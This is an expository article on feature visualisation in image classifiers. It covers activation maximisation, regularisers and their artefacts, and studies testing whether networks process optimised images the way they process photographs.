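# Unrealistic feature visualisations and what they reveal about how networks process natural images

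## What a feature visualisation is and what people infer from it

A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that a computer builds step by step to produce a high response in one chosen part of a neural network. Researchers make these images to learn what that part does. Many look unlike any photograph. An image built for the category "bell pepper", for example, may show shiny green fragments of pepper scattered over the frame but no whole pepper. The network normally processes photographs, so anyone who uses such an image to explain how it does this is assuming that a conclusion drawn from one kind of input also holds for another. Researchers disagree about how often such conclusions hold.

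### Classifiers, layers, units and activations

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each category on a fixed list. The image is a grid of numbers, one for each colour in each pixel. Much work on feature visualisation uses classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard training set holds about 1.3 million images in 1,000 categories. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until it assigns high probability to the right labels.

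The network turns pixels into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. A unit is one component of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) uses "unit" to mean either a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional layer. A neuron computes $u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, which means it multiplies each incoming number by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant $b$, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. A channel applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and experimenters can average the resulting responses to get one number for the channel.

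Each unit in a classifier's last layer stands for one category, so we know in advance what it represents. The units between the input and the last layer are not assigned categories. CaffeNet, a classifier used in many of the early studies, has two late layers of 4,096 unlabelled units each.

### From preferred stimuli to activation maximisation

In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat different images on a screen while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, starts from this experiment. The images that excite a cell most are called its "preferred stimuli", and researchers can look for the preferred stimuli of a unit in an artificial neural network too.

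The obvious way to find out what a unit responds to is to run a large set of natural images (photographs like those in the training set, or like those the network will receive in use) through the network and keep the ones that activate the unit most. These photographs are called dataset examples, and researchers commonly look at the top nine for each unit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this requires testing every unit on a large collection, which may not include the photograph that would make clear what the unit responds to. They also note that a photograph contains many things at once, so if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that picture alone whether it is responding to the bird or the branch.

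Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed dropping the collection. They had "restricted" themselves "needlessly", they wrote, to images that already existed. If $f(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit for an image $x$, one can ask for the best image among all possible images:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f(x)$$

The image $x^*$ is the one that produces the largest activation. Erhan and colleagues called the search for it activation maximisation, and their version also fixed the overall magnitude of the image, $\|x\| = \rho$. They measured activation before the nonlinear step, where a first-layer unit outputs $w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Without the constraint, increasing the contrast of a favourable image would raise this output indefinitely. Fixing the magnitude puts the maximum at $x^* = \rho\, w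 / \|w\|$, which is the unit's own weights drawn as a picture. The picture is close to a full description of the unit, because (up to two constants) the response to any other image depends only on its overlap with $x^*$. Deeper units receive their input through nonlinear steps, so their responses are not guaranteed to depend only on this overlap.

No formula gives the answer for a deep unit, so the computer climbs towards it. It starts from random noise and calculates the derivative of the activation with respect to each pixel. That derivative, as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) explains, describes how to change the pixel's colour so that the activation goes up. The computer then shifts the whole image a little in that direction,

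$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon \frac{\partial f(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the step size, and repeats until the activation passes a threshold or the steps run out. Training uses the same calculus to change the parameters; here the parameters stay frozen and the image changes. The climb may end on a local peak, with a higher one elsewhere.

Erhan and colleagues tried this on networks trained on handwritten digits (28 × 28 pixels) and on 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran it from nine random starts per unit and were surprised that most runs arrived at roughly the same picture. With 20 × 20 patches, the runs no longer converged on a single solution. They doubted that one simple picture could represent a high-layer unit once images got large, though they expected convolutional networks to give good visualisations again.

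One of their networks could generate images, so they also had it produce samples with a chosen unit switched on. These samples were much more likely to belong to the data than the maximised images were. With a maximised image, they wrote, "it is up to us to decide which examples would 'fit' these features". Such images are now called off-distribution, meaning that they are so unlike the training inputs that they have very low probability under the training distribution. The formula allows this because it takes the maximum over every possible grid of numbers, and photographs are a vanishingly small share of those grids.

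The early work used networks that learn without labels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the method to image classifiers. Maximising the activation alone tends to produce something like static, so later researchers added regularisers (penalties or constraints that make the image smoother or more natural-looking), and *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several of them to get more recognisable pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published images for every channel of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier also known as Inception-V1, and critics have since mostly tested their version. The method is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied it to a vision transformer, which relies on attention between image patches rather than on sliding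 filters as GoogLeNet does.

### What proponents expected the images to show

Erhan and colleagues hoped only that the maximising pattern could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing", meaning a first approximation.

Olah and colleagues went further, arguing that optimisation helps to show what a model actually responds to because "it separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". *Feature Visualization* illustrates this by placing dataset examples beside optimised images, under captions such as "Baseball—or stripes?" and "Clouds—or fluffiness?". The implied reasoning is that a photograph of a baseball contains red stitching, a white sphere and often a hand or some grass, so it is hard to tell from the top-ranked photographs which of these activates a unit. An optimiser that starts from noise should add grass only if grass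 raises the activation. So if the optimised image contains stripes but no ball, stripes are enough to activate the unit.

The argument supports the claim that the pattern in a feature visualisation is enough to excite the unit. It leaves open whether the same pattern is what excites the unit when the network receives a photograph of a baseball.

The causal reading has nonetheless persisted. *Curve Detectors*, a later article about a family of units that respond to curved lines, states the belief that feature visualisation, together with experiments that trace which parts of an image drive a unit, can "establish a causal link", since "running it in reverse" produces a curve. It treats generality, meaning how wide a variety of curves the units respond to, as a separate question. Zhu and Cangelosi repeated Olah's sentence about causes and correlates almost word for word in 2025. Other work infers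 less from the images. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used optimised images to check whether certain directions in a network's activations matched human concepts such as "car" and "cat". The images showed exaggerated features of the target concepts, which the paper interpreted as "suggesting a degree of alignment", and it noted that strongly matching photographs showed consistent patterns.

Olah and colleagues wrote in their conclusion, "By itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding." They presented it as one building block to combine with other tools.

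### Prediction, route and cause

Someone who looks at a visualisation and says "this unit detects dog snouts" may mean several different things, and much of the argument over the method comes from confusing them.

On the weakest reading, a feature visualisation lets a person predict which natural images will excite the unit. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) made this claim testable. A participant studies reference images for a unit, then sees two new photographs, chooses the one that excites the unit strongly, and rates their confidence from 1 to 3. Guessing gives 50% correct. The experimenters compare results with synthetic reference images, natural ones and none at all. Geirhos and colleagues treat prediction as the least that "understanding" a unit can involve. In their view,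 a visualisation gives no meaningful understanding of the unit if it does not help anyone predict the activation $f(x)$ for a new image $x$, even just whether it is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum.

A route claim is about the processing path, which is the pattern of units that an input activates in each layer of the network. People who use a visualisation of the "cat" unit to explain how the network recognises cats assume that the synthetic cat activates much the same earlier units as photographed cats do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this assumption in GoogLeNet and found that it was false through most of the network.

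People also infer that the features visible in a visualisation cause the activation when the network processes a photograph. An intervention can test this. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) assumes that someone who knows the cause should be able to predict what happens when a square covers part of a photograph, such as a dog's head. Participants see two such occlusions and judge which changes the activation more.

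Any of these claims can fail while another holds. If signals from a synthetic cat and from photographed cats reach the "cat" unit through different intermediate units, the route claim is false, but a person who has seen the synthetic cat will still pick out cat photographs correctly. Olah and colleagues found a unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cat faces, fox faces and car bodies. Such a unit is called polysemantic because it responds to unrelated inputs. Its visualisation might show only a cat's face, activate exactly the earlier units that photographed cats activate, and correctly display what excites the unit in those photographs, but the reader would still wrongly predict that the unit doesn't respond to cars.

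A reader can also predict correctly which images excite a unit while being wrong about what in them causes the response. Some methods draw the visualisation with a generator, a second network trained to produce realistic pictures. Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study and which from the generator. If the unit responds to snouts and the generator supplies the rest of the dog, a reader will correctly predict that dog photographs excite the unit, but wrongly expect that covering the ears would change its response.

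### Uninformative images and misleading ones

The way a visualisation fails affects what people infer from it. Nguyen and colleagues show an image that they optimised for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit with no regulariser. The network classifies the image as a bell pepper, but a person sees coloured noise. Readers can tell that the image doesn't show them how the network recognises peppers, so they look for other evidence.

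Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking graphic can give people a strong feeling of comprehension whether or not it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes on the inputs in question. They borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a unit responds to white noise, the static of an untuned television. Activation maximisation may return a plain grey square for this unit. This happens if the activation rises with the probability density of an image under a Gaussian distribution. The density is highest at the centre, where every pixel has its average value and the image is flat grey. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, almost all random draws land in a thin shell far from the centre, and every one of them looks like static. The grey square does maximise the activation, but someone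 who concludes from it that the unit detects smooth grey surfaces is wrong, because the unit responds to static.

In the two-photograph test, an uninformative image should leave participants near 50% with low confidence, while a misleading one should produce wrong answers with high confidence. An average score can hide this difference, because a set of visualisations that helps with most units but badly misleads on a few may score the same as one that helps a little on every unit.

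Regularisers, which were introduced because unregularised images were uninformative, complicate this. They make a picture smoother and more recognisable, so it suggests an interpretation to the reader, but whether that interpretation is true depends on the unit. Choosing images by eye adds to the problem. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies the method to a model of how brain regions respond, and cautions that the optimised stimuli exceed anything in the natural distribution, so it is risky to infer from them what a region "really encodes". For a region associated with faces, every run produced something face-like, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. The paper recommends choosing representative images by inspection. This is understandable, but a researcher who expects faces and keeps the most face-like picture is selecting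 evidence to fit that expectation.

Visualisations of ordinary units can also mislead, and Olah and colleagues give an example from their own work. A simple optimisation for a GoogLeNet unit produced eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images together, with an added term that rewarded differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had curves bending upwards, so they revised the guess to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly supported this, including a photograph of a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

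## How optimisation produces images unlike photographs

Activation maximisation starts with random noise and changes it in small steps. At each step, the network processes the current image up to the chosen unit. The computer then works back through the same layers, using the chain rule to calculate the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each colour value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 of these values. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for each of their GoogLeNet pictures.

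The picture depends on which number the experimenter chooses to raise. A neuron at one position responds to one part of the image. A channel's response adds up over all positions, so an image that contains the right pattern everywhere scores higher than one that contains it once. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. For a category such as "bee", the experimenter can raise either the last layer's raw score or the probability that the network calculates from all the raw scores. The probability also goes up when the scores of the other categories go down, so an image that maximises it may show little of the bee. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from raw scores, though they thought this might be because the probability is harder to optimise.

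Optimising an image to activate a unit, with no further constraint, produces noise and fine repeating patterns that activate the unit strongly. "Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) calls the result "a kind of neural network optical illusion". The patterns are high-frequency, meaning that brightness changes from one pixel to the next, whereas photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, which are gradual changes over wider areas. Adjusting the step size doesn't remove the noise. Running the optimisation for a long time usually also brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns still dominate.

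### How strides and pooling put a grid into the gradient

Optimised images look unlike photographs partly because of how convolutional networks shrink an image as they process it. A strided convolution does this by moving its filter two or more pixels at a time. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 × 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves over a 16 × 16 image in steps of two, so exactly one weight applies to each pixel. In every 2 × 2 block, the sum of the filter's outputs has a derivative of 1 with respect to three pixels and −1 with respect to the fourth, whatever the image shows. Each step of gradient ascent on this sum therefore brightens three pixels in each block and darkens the fourth, which produces a grid. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, all four weights would apply to every pixel away from the border. Those pixels would all have the same derivative,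 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, and no grid would form.

Overlapping filters cause a similar problem. When a filter three pixels wide moves in steps of two, every second pixel falls under two filter positions and the others under one. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) described this effect in networks that generate images, where it produces visible checkerboards, and pointed out that computing the gradient of a convolutional layer involves the same operation.

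Max pooling, another way to shrink the image, keeps only the largest number in each small window. The gradient therefore passes to that one position and is zero at its neighbours, whereas average pooling shares it equally. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured how much high-frequency content the gradient contains at different depths of ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier. The amount jumped at each max-pooling step, and the measurements clearly diverged from these when average pooling replaced max pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend to the trained one. Random weights contain no information about photographs, so this part of the high-frequency content must come from the architecture. The researchers were studying maps of which pixels matter in a given image, so their measurements concern single gradients. In activation maximisation, a pattern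 that recurs in the gradient at every step accumulates in the picture.

Olah and colleagues considered strides and pooling an important part of the cause but wrote that they didn't fully understand why the patterns form.

### The connection with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. Attackers usually make one by computing derivatives with respect to the pixels and changing the pixels in the direction the derivatives indicate, as in activation maximisation. The attacker starts from a photograph and keeps the total change small, whereas activation maximisation starts from noise and, in its unconstrained form, has no limit on the change.

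Very small changes can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. If each of the 150,528 values moves by a small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, the activation rises by roughly

$$\epsilon \sum_i \left| \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i} \right|,$$

where $s$ is the activation and $x_i$ is one colour value. Each term may be tiny, but the sum need not be. A smooth change makes neighbouring pixels move together, so some move in the helpful direction and others in the harmful one, and their effects partly cancel. Only a change that is free to vary from pixel to pixel collects the full sum, which gives the optimiser a reason to use high frequencies even in a network without strides.

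Whether the resulting patterns are artefacts depends on whether the network uses them when it processes photographs. The unit does respond to them, and Zhu and Cangelosi cite research in which networks generalised well by using textures and high-frequency features that people may not recognise. Some of what looks like noise could therefore be information that the network uses. However, Muzellec and colleagues found that a gradient with its high frequencies removed predicted the effect of small changes to an image almost as well as the full gradient did. The grid patterns are the best candidates for removal because they appear even in an untrained network. A researcher who suppresses other high-frequency patterns is assuming that they matter little to how the network processes photographs. Odena and colleagues suspected that uneven gradients might also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial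 examples, but they had not investigated this.

### The usual remedies and the marks they leave

The total-variation penalty attacks the noise most directly. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

$$R_{TV}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\Big(|x_p - x_{\mathrm{below}(p)}| + |x_p - x_{\mathrm{right}(p)}|\Big),$$

where $p$ runs over the image's $N$ pixels and each pixel is compared with the one below it and the one to its right. Each step of the climb then raises the activation while lowering this sum. Take a 224 × 224 grey image with values between 0 and 1. A black-and-white checkerboard of single pixels has a penalty of almost 2, while one sharp edge down the middle of a blank image has a penalty of only 1/224, or about 0.0045. Stripes one pixel wide have a penalty of about 1. The penalty therefore tolerates a few outlines but treats hair, grass and woven cloth much as it treats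 noise, so images made with it tend to have flat patches and too little fine texture.

Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect, but also softens edges. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* reported that a blur that weakens during the run works as well as total variation if combined with jitter. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) proposed Sobolev-type smoothing as another alternative to the penalty, within a general framework for the earlier schemes.

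Jitter means shifting the image by a random number of pixels before each step. A checkerboard depends on exact alignment with the network's grid, and a shift of one pixel puts its bright squares where the dark ones were. Over many steps, contributions from different shifts partly cancel. Odena and colleagues compared two runs of DeepDream, a program that amplifies whatever patterns a layer responds to. The artefacts were severe when the network stayed in a fixed position over the image and weaker when it moved at each step. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) gives a formula for jitter in which the optimiser works on the expected result over all shifts, and each step samples one of them. Jitter makes pictures crisp, but according to *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* it does not correct unnatural colours or stop fragments from repeating without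 forming a sensible whole.

Rotation and scaling extend the same idea. Olah and colleagues padded the image, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. A 5-degree rotation moves a point that is 100 pixels from the centre by nearly 9 pixels, so a pattern that works only in one exact position contributes little to the average. If a unit did depend on exact orientation or size, its picture would show this less precisely. *SALVE* (2025) still used padding, jitter, scaling and rotation to visualise sparse autoencoder features. These features are directions in a layer's activations, found by training a second network to reconstruct the activations from a few features at a time.

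Optimisation in Fourier space treats an image as a sum of waves and adjusts the strength of each one, from broad waves that cross the frame once to fine ones that alternate at every pixel. This changes the path of optimisation if the waves are rescaled so that fine ones change more slowly. Without rescaling, a plain gradient step is the same as in pixel space, because the Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles up to a constant and so leaves the steepest direction unchanged. Dividing each wave's derivative by its frequency, for example, makes stripes one pixel wide, which go through 112 cycles in 224 pixels, build up 112 times more slowly than a one-cycle wave with the same derivative. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the Fourier form itself with suppressing high frequencies, but the update they write down has no rescaling. If they ran it as written, the suppression must have come from the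 random shifts, scalings and rotations that they also applied.

Rescaling leaves every peak where it was but can lead the optimisation to a different one. Olah and colleagues couldn't be sure whether it does this or only speeds up the optimisation. Ordinary gradient steps kept improving the image as the number of steps was increased exponentially, so they might eventually have reached the same peak. But with all other regularisers switched off, rescaling still seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns. If a run stops before it reaches a peak, the broad shapes will have had more chance to develop than the fine detail. Olah and colleagues also used measurements from the training set to remove the usual correlations between colours, so the palette of their pictures partly reflects the colour statistics of ImageNet. A later method, MACO, goes further and fixes the strength of each wave at its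 value in natural images.

The strongest remedy is a learned generator, which Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced to activation maximisation in 2016. A generator $G$ turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image that resembles its training data. The computer searches for the $z$ that maximises $s(G(z))$, so it can only return images that $G$ can produce. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared images from seven methods and judged that the generator's images had more natural colours and more realistic overall structure. They called this judgement subjective, and they had helped to develop the method. As in the example of the snout and the dog, the generator may add parts that the unit doesn't respond to. If the unit responds to a pattern that $G$ can't produce, the search returns whichever available image activates the unit most.

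All these remedies make the pictures easier to read, but the pictures still don't pass for photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish visualisations made with Olah's method from natural images, and it classified 99.49% of held-out images correctly. They also observed that visualisations usually activate units far more strongly than natural images do.

### The regulariser as an assumption about images

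When the remedy is a penalty, the computer solves

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[s(x) - \lambda R(x)\right],$$

where $R(x)$ is large for images that the experimenter wants to avoid and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, rewrite this as a statement about probability. The exponential function is increasing, so the same image also maximises

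$$\pi(x) \propto e^{s(x) - \lambda R(x)} = e^{s(x)} \cdot e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The optimised picture is the mode, or highest point, of a density that combines two factors. One factor depends only on the unit, while the other depends only on the regulariser and has the form of an image prior, an assumption about which images are probable before we consider the unit.

If $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ matched the true distribution of photographs, it would contribute only correct information about what photographs look like, but no simple penalty comes close. Under total variation, blank images of any shade are the most probable, and two images with the same sum of neighbouring differences are equally probable even if one shows a dog and the other shows scattered blobs. At a smooth peak, the derivatives of the two terms balance, $\nabla s = \lambda \nabla R$. Changing the image further would still raise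 the unit's activation, and changing it back would still lower the penalty. The image is therefore a compromise between the two terms, and we can't tell from the image alone which parts come from which term.

The other remedies also introduce assumptions, though they are not penalties. Jitter replaces $s(x)$ with its average over shifted copies of the image. A generator acts like an infinite penalty on every image it cannot produce. Fourier rescaling introduces its assumption by changing which images the optimisation reaches before it stops. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) describes regularisation as a further "pre-interpretation" that we need before the picture makes any intuitive sense to us.

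### Why a perfect optimiser still returns an atypical image

Even if the prior is exactly right and the optimiser always finds the highest peak, the picture can look unlike almost every image the prior describes. Huszár's white-noise unit, with its plain grey square, was one example, and we can quantify the effect in another artificial case.

Let every colour value follow a standard Gaussian distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), independently of the others, in $d = 150{,}528$ dimensions. The correct penalty for this distribution is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2$, half the squared length of the image. Let the unit's score be $5\,w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a fixed pattern of length 1. The optimiser maximises

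$$5\,w\cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x\|^2 .$$

The gradient is $5w - x$, which is zero at $x^* = 5w$. The best image is the pattern $w$ scaled to length 5, and its score is $5\,w \cdot 5w = 25$.

To see what typical images look like under the same density, complete the square:

$$e^{5w\cdot x - \frac{1}{2}\|x\|^2} \propto e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|x-5w\|^2}.$$

This is a Gaussian centred on $5w$, so a random sample equals $5w$ plus independent noise in every colour value. Its expected squared length is $25 + 150{,}528 = 150{,}553$, so its length is about 388, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Samples of length 5 therefore practically never occur. A bound that Zhou and colleagues prove implies that, even without the unit's term, the probability that a sample has less than half its usual length is below $e^{-21{,}168}$.

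The samples score 25 on average, the same as the optimised image, so they illustrate what activates the unit equally well. But the optimised image shows a clean, faint $w$ on grey, with a typical colour value of about 0.013, while a sample looks like static, with typical values of about 1. $w$ accounts for less than a thousandth of a sample's squared length. The two agree on average in the direction of $w$, but differ in the other 150,527 directions, which don't affect the unit. The optimiser sets the image to zero in those directions because zero is the most probable value, while a typical image varies in all of them.

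The figure of 388 does not apply to photographs, which are not Gaussian, have correlated neighbouring pixels and contain objects. But where part of an image doesn't affect the unit's activation, the optimiser still fills it with whatever is most probable under the prior, which is often something bland. A plain background in a visualisation is therefore poor evidence that the unit responds best to objects on plain backgrounds.

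In real networks, the optimised image is often extreme in the unit's own direction too. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* found that its optimised stimulus activated the model's face area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The Gaussian example doesn't reproduce this gap because its penalty is strong enough to keep the score at the level of typical samples.

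### Changing the regulariser and keeping the unit

If part of a picture comes from the regulariser, changing the regulariser should change the picture even when the unit stays the same. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images by removing noise in stages. They took 30 raw channels and 30 sparse autoencoder features from one layer, then varied one group of settings at a time, trying four levels of each parameter. They optimised the compressed version of the image that the model works on. They judged the results by eye because the field has no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is.

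Optimisation normally began from a picture that the model had generated while the target feature was amplified. Without this starting image, every channel tested produced high-frequency noise. The starting image could also persist in the result. At one of the three stages examined, a feature that otherwise gave clear human figures produced plain images that resembled the starting picture.

The best settings depended on the target. Raw channels gave better pictures with mild total variation and smoothed gradients, while the autoencoder features were so sensitive to smoothing that the final settings left both out. The choice of settings can also affect how a feature is interpreted. Feature 14's picture was at first a muddy texture, and someone who saw only that picture might have called it a texture feature. Stronger random transformations, along with a penalty that kept the average and spread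 of the image's values near those of a standard Gaussian, turned the texture into a clean cable-like structure, consistent with the feature's dataset examples.

The sweep shows that the regulariser can change what a reader concludes. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' chosen settings, because they selected them by how good the images looked, and an attractive image of the wrong thing would also have passed. For feature 14, the dataset examples provide a separate check. The experiment also used a generative model, and the best settings for a classifier may differ.

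The study of the face area includes a smaller comparison of the same kind, between a stimulus optimised for that region in grey and another optimised in colour. The predicted responses were almost equal, 0.339 and 0.343, but the researchers found the colour version easier to recognise as a face. Someone might think the clearer picture shows more about the region, but the predicted responses give almost no reason to think so.

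Olah and colleagues also obtained quite different pictures with and without their rescaled Fourier coordinates, but noted that a fair comparison was hard because the best settings differ between the two. In all these comparisons, the researchers judged how the pictures look. None of them showed different versions to different groups of people and measured which group better predicted the network's response to new photographs.

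### Repetition, colour and texture as evidence about a unit

Optimising a channel rewards repetition, because the responses add up over positions. Many classifiers also average over positions just before the last layer, so optimising a category unit rewards repetition in a similar way. Repeated fragments in a visualisation may therefore come from the objective, though they may also show that the network detects local parts and ignores how they fit together. Zhu and Cangelosi found that MobileNet, a small classifier, produced clusters of ladybirds and butterflies, and they read this as "a strong reliance on local features". Other convolutional networks in their study gave more coherent images, so the difference could reflect a real property of MobileNet. It could also come from using the same number of steps for all four networks, given how much the best settings varied in Szokalski and Modrzejewski's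 sweep. One could test Zhu and Cangelosi's interpretation by cutting photographs of ladybirds into pieces, rearranging the pieces and measuring how much MobileNet's "ladybird" score falls.

Colour is doubtful evidence of what a unit responds to because it depends partly on the optimisation method. Jitter combined with a total variation penalty leaves unnatural colours in place, while the colour correction in *Feature Visualization* applies the training set's palette. A green background may therefore mean that the unit responds to green, or that the chosen coordinates made green easy for the optimiser to produce. Comparing the unit's activation on photographs before and after removing their colour would help distinguish these explanations.

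A weak penalty leaves fine patterns from the strides and pooling, which a reader may mistake for fur or fabric. A strong penalty can remove real fur and leave a smooth shape, so that a unit that responds to hair seems to respond to outlines. If the texture changes with the strength of the penalty while the activation stays nearly the same, a reader can't tell from the picture alone which interpretation is right.

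## Whether networks process visualisations as they process photographs

To test whether networks process visualisations as they process photographs, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the two kinds of image produce in each layer of a network. If some earlier units respond to paws and others to whiskers, different photographs of cats should activate many of the same units, and so should a good visualisation of "cat".

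The researchers got the idea from a network they had altered on purpose. They had added a small circuit that detected whether the input was a photograph or a visualisation and routed the signal accordingly, so a unit's visualisation showed nothing about how that unit processed photographs. They then looked for a similar split in GoogLeNet, an unaltered network.

They used Olah's method to visualise units in the last layer because each of these units has a known category, so they knew which photographs to compare its visualisation with. At every layer, they measured the similarity between photographs from the same category, between photographs from different categories, and between visualisations and photographs of the category they were meant to show. They treated the similarity of same-category photographs as the most that could be expected of a good visualisation, and the similarity of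 different-category photographs as the level expected of unrelated images.

### How the comparison works

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as a part of the network that starts at the first layer and ends at the unit under study. In the simplest case, each unit is either on the path (1) or off it (0), and two paths overlap in a layer to the extent that their ones and zeros match. Real activations vary in strength, so the researchers correlate the activations themselves.

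They use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank in the layer. The result is 1 if two images put the units in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Take an invented layer of five units. A photograph of a cat gives activations of 9, 6, 4, 2 and 1, and a visualisation gives 30, 90, 70, 50 and 10. The first unit drops from first place to fourth, the next three each move up one place, and the last stays where it is. If $d$ is the change in a unit's rank and $n$ the number of units, the correlation is

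$$1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6(9+1+1+1+0)}{5 \times 24} = 0.4.$$

The visualisation's activations are much larger, as they usually are, but this makes no difference because only the order counts.

GoogLeNet has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the largest outputs 802,816 numbers per image. Correlating two outputs of that size takes about a third of a second, and the researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different categories in ImageNet's validation set would take about 1,800 years. They therefore picked 10 categories at random, made 10 visualisations for each, and dropped the photographs that the network misclassified. From the remaining pairs, they used every tenth pair of photographs from the same category, every hundredth pair from different categories, and every fifth pair of a visualisation and a photograph. With 50 validation photographs per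 category, the last sample had about 100 pairs per category, out of at most 500.

Raw correlations differ between layers for reasons that have nothing to do with visualisations, so they rescaled them. If $v$ is the average similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same category, $w$ the average between photographs of the same category, and $b$ the average between photographs of different categories, the score is

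$$\frac{v-b}{w-b}.$$

A visualisation scores 1 if it is as similar to photographs of its category as those photographs are to one another, and 0 if it is only as similar to them as photographs of other categories are. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the scaling.

| Layer | Same category ($w$) | Different categories ($b$) | Visualisation and photograph ($v$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
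| Early | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.7 |

In the middle layer, the visualisation has a correlation of 0.22 with the photographs, but unrelated photographs reach 0.20, so the score is only 0.1. In the early layer, the score of 0.5 depends on a raw difference of 0.01. Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers in which $w$ and $b$ differed by less than 0.01, but a layer just above that threshold would still have a very unstable score. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, which makes the depth at which it starts to rise less precise.

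### What the comparison found

In roughly the first two thirds of GoogLeNet's layers, visualisations were about as similar to photographs of their own category as photographs of unrelated categories were. The similarity rose in the last third. Pearson correlation and cosine similarity, two other ways to compare lists of numbers, gave the same result. Because cosine similarity is much faster to compute, the researchers used it on every pair from their 10 categories, which makes it unlikely that subsampling produced the effect.

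Geirhos and colleagues accept that a visualisation may differ from photographs in low-level features such as edges and colours. They object to the mismatch in the middle and later layers, which Olah and colleagues had described as responding to object parts and complex concepts. A visualisation that explains how the network recognises cats should at least activate the same units for cat parts as photographs of cats do. They conclude that feature visualisation "does not explain how neural networks process natural images".

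The rise in the last third is weak evidence for the method. A last-layer unit's raw score is a weighted sum of the activations just before it, so the optimiser can raise it only by increasing activations with positive weights or reducing those with negative ones. Photographs of cats also get a high "cat" score through these weights. Some similarity near the end of the network therefore follows from how the image was made, whatever path the signal took. The researchers caution that similar activations in late layers can arise through different paths.

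*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the comparison using Pearson correlation and 50 randomly chosen categories. Ordinary visualisations again had low correlations with photographs through most of the network, which makes it less likely that the original result was due to an unusual set of 10 categories. But the layer names in the experiment belong to GoogLeNet, so the result isn't evidence about other networks.

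### Whether unfamiliar images would fail anyway

An anonymous reviewer asked Geirhos and colleagues whether visualisations fail simply because they are off-distribution. GoogLeNet might process any unfamiliar image unusually, even a photograph.

To find out, the researchers used two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet but is different enough that standard classifiers lose roughly 10–15% in accuracy. NINCO differs more, since none of its photographs belong to an ImageNet category. For each dataset, they recalculated the same-category and different-category similarities from its photographs, then used these to rescale the original visualisation results.

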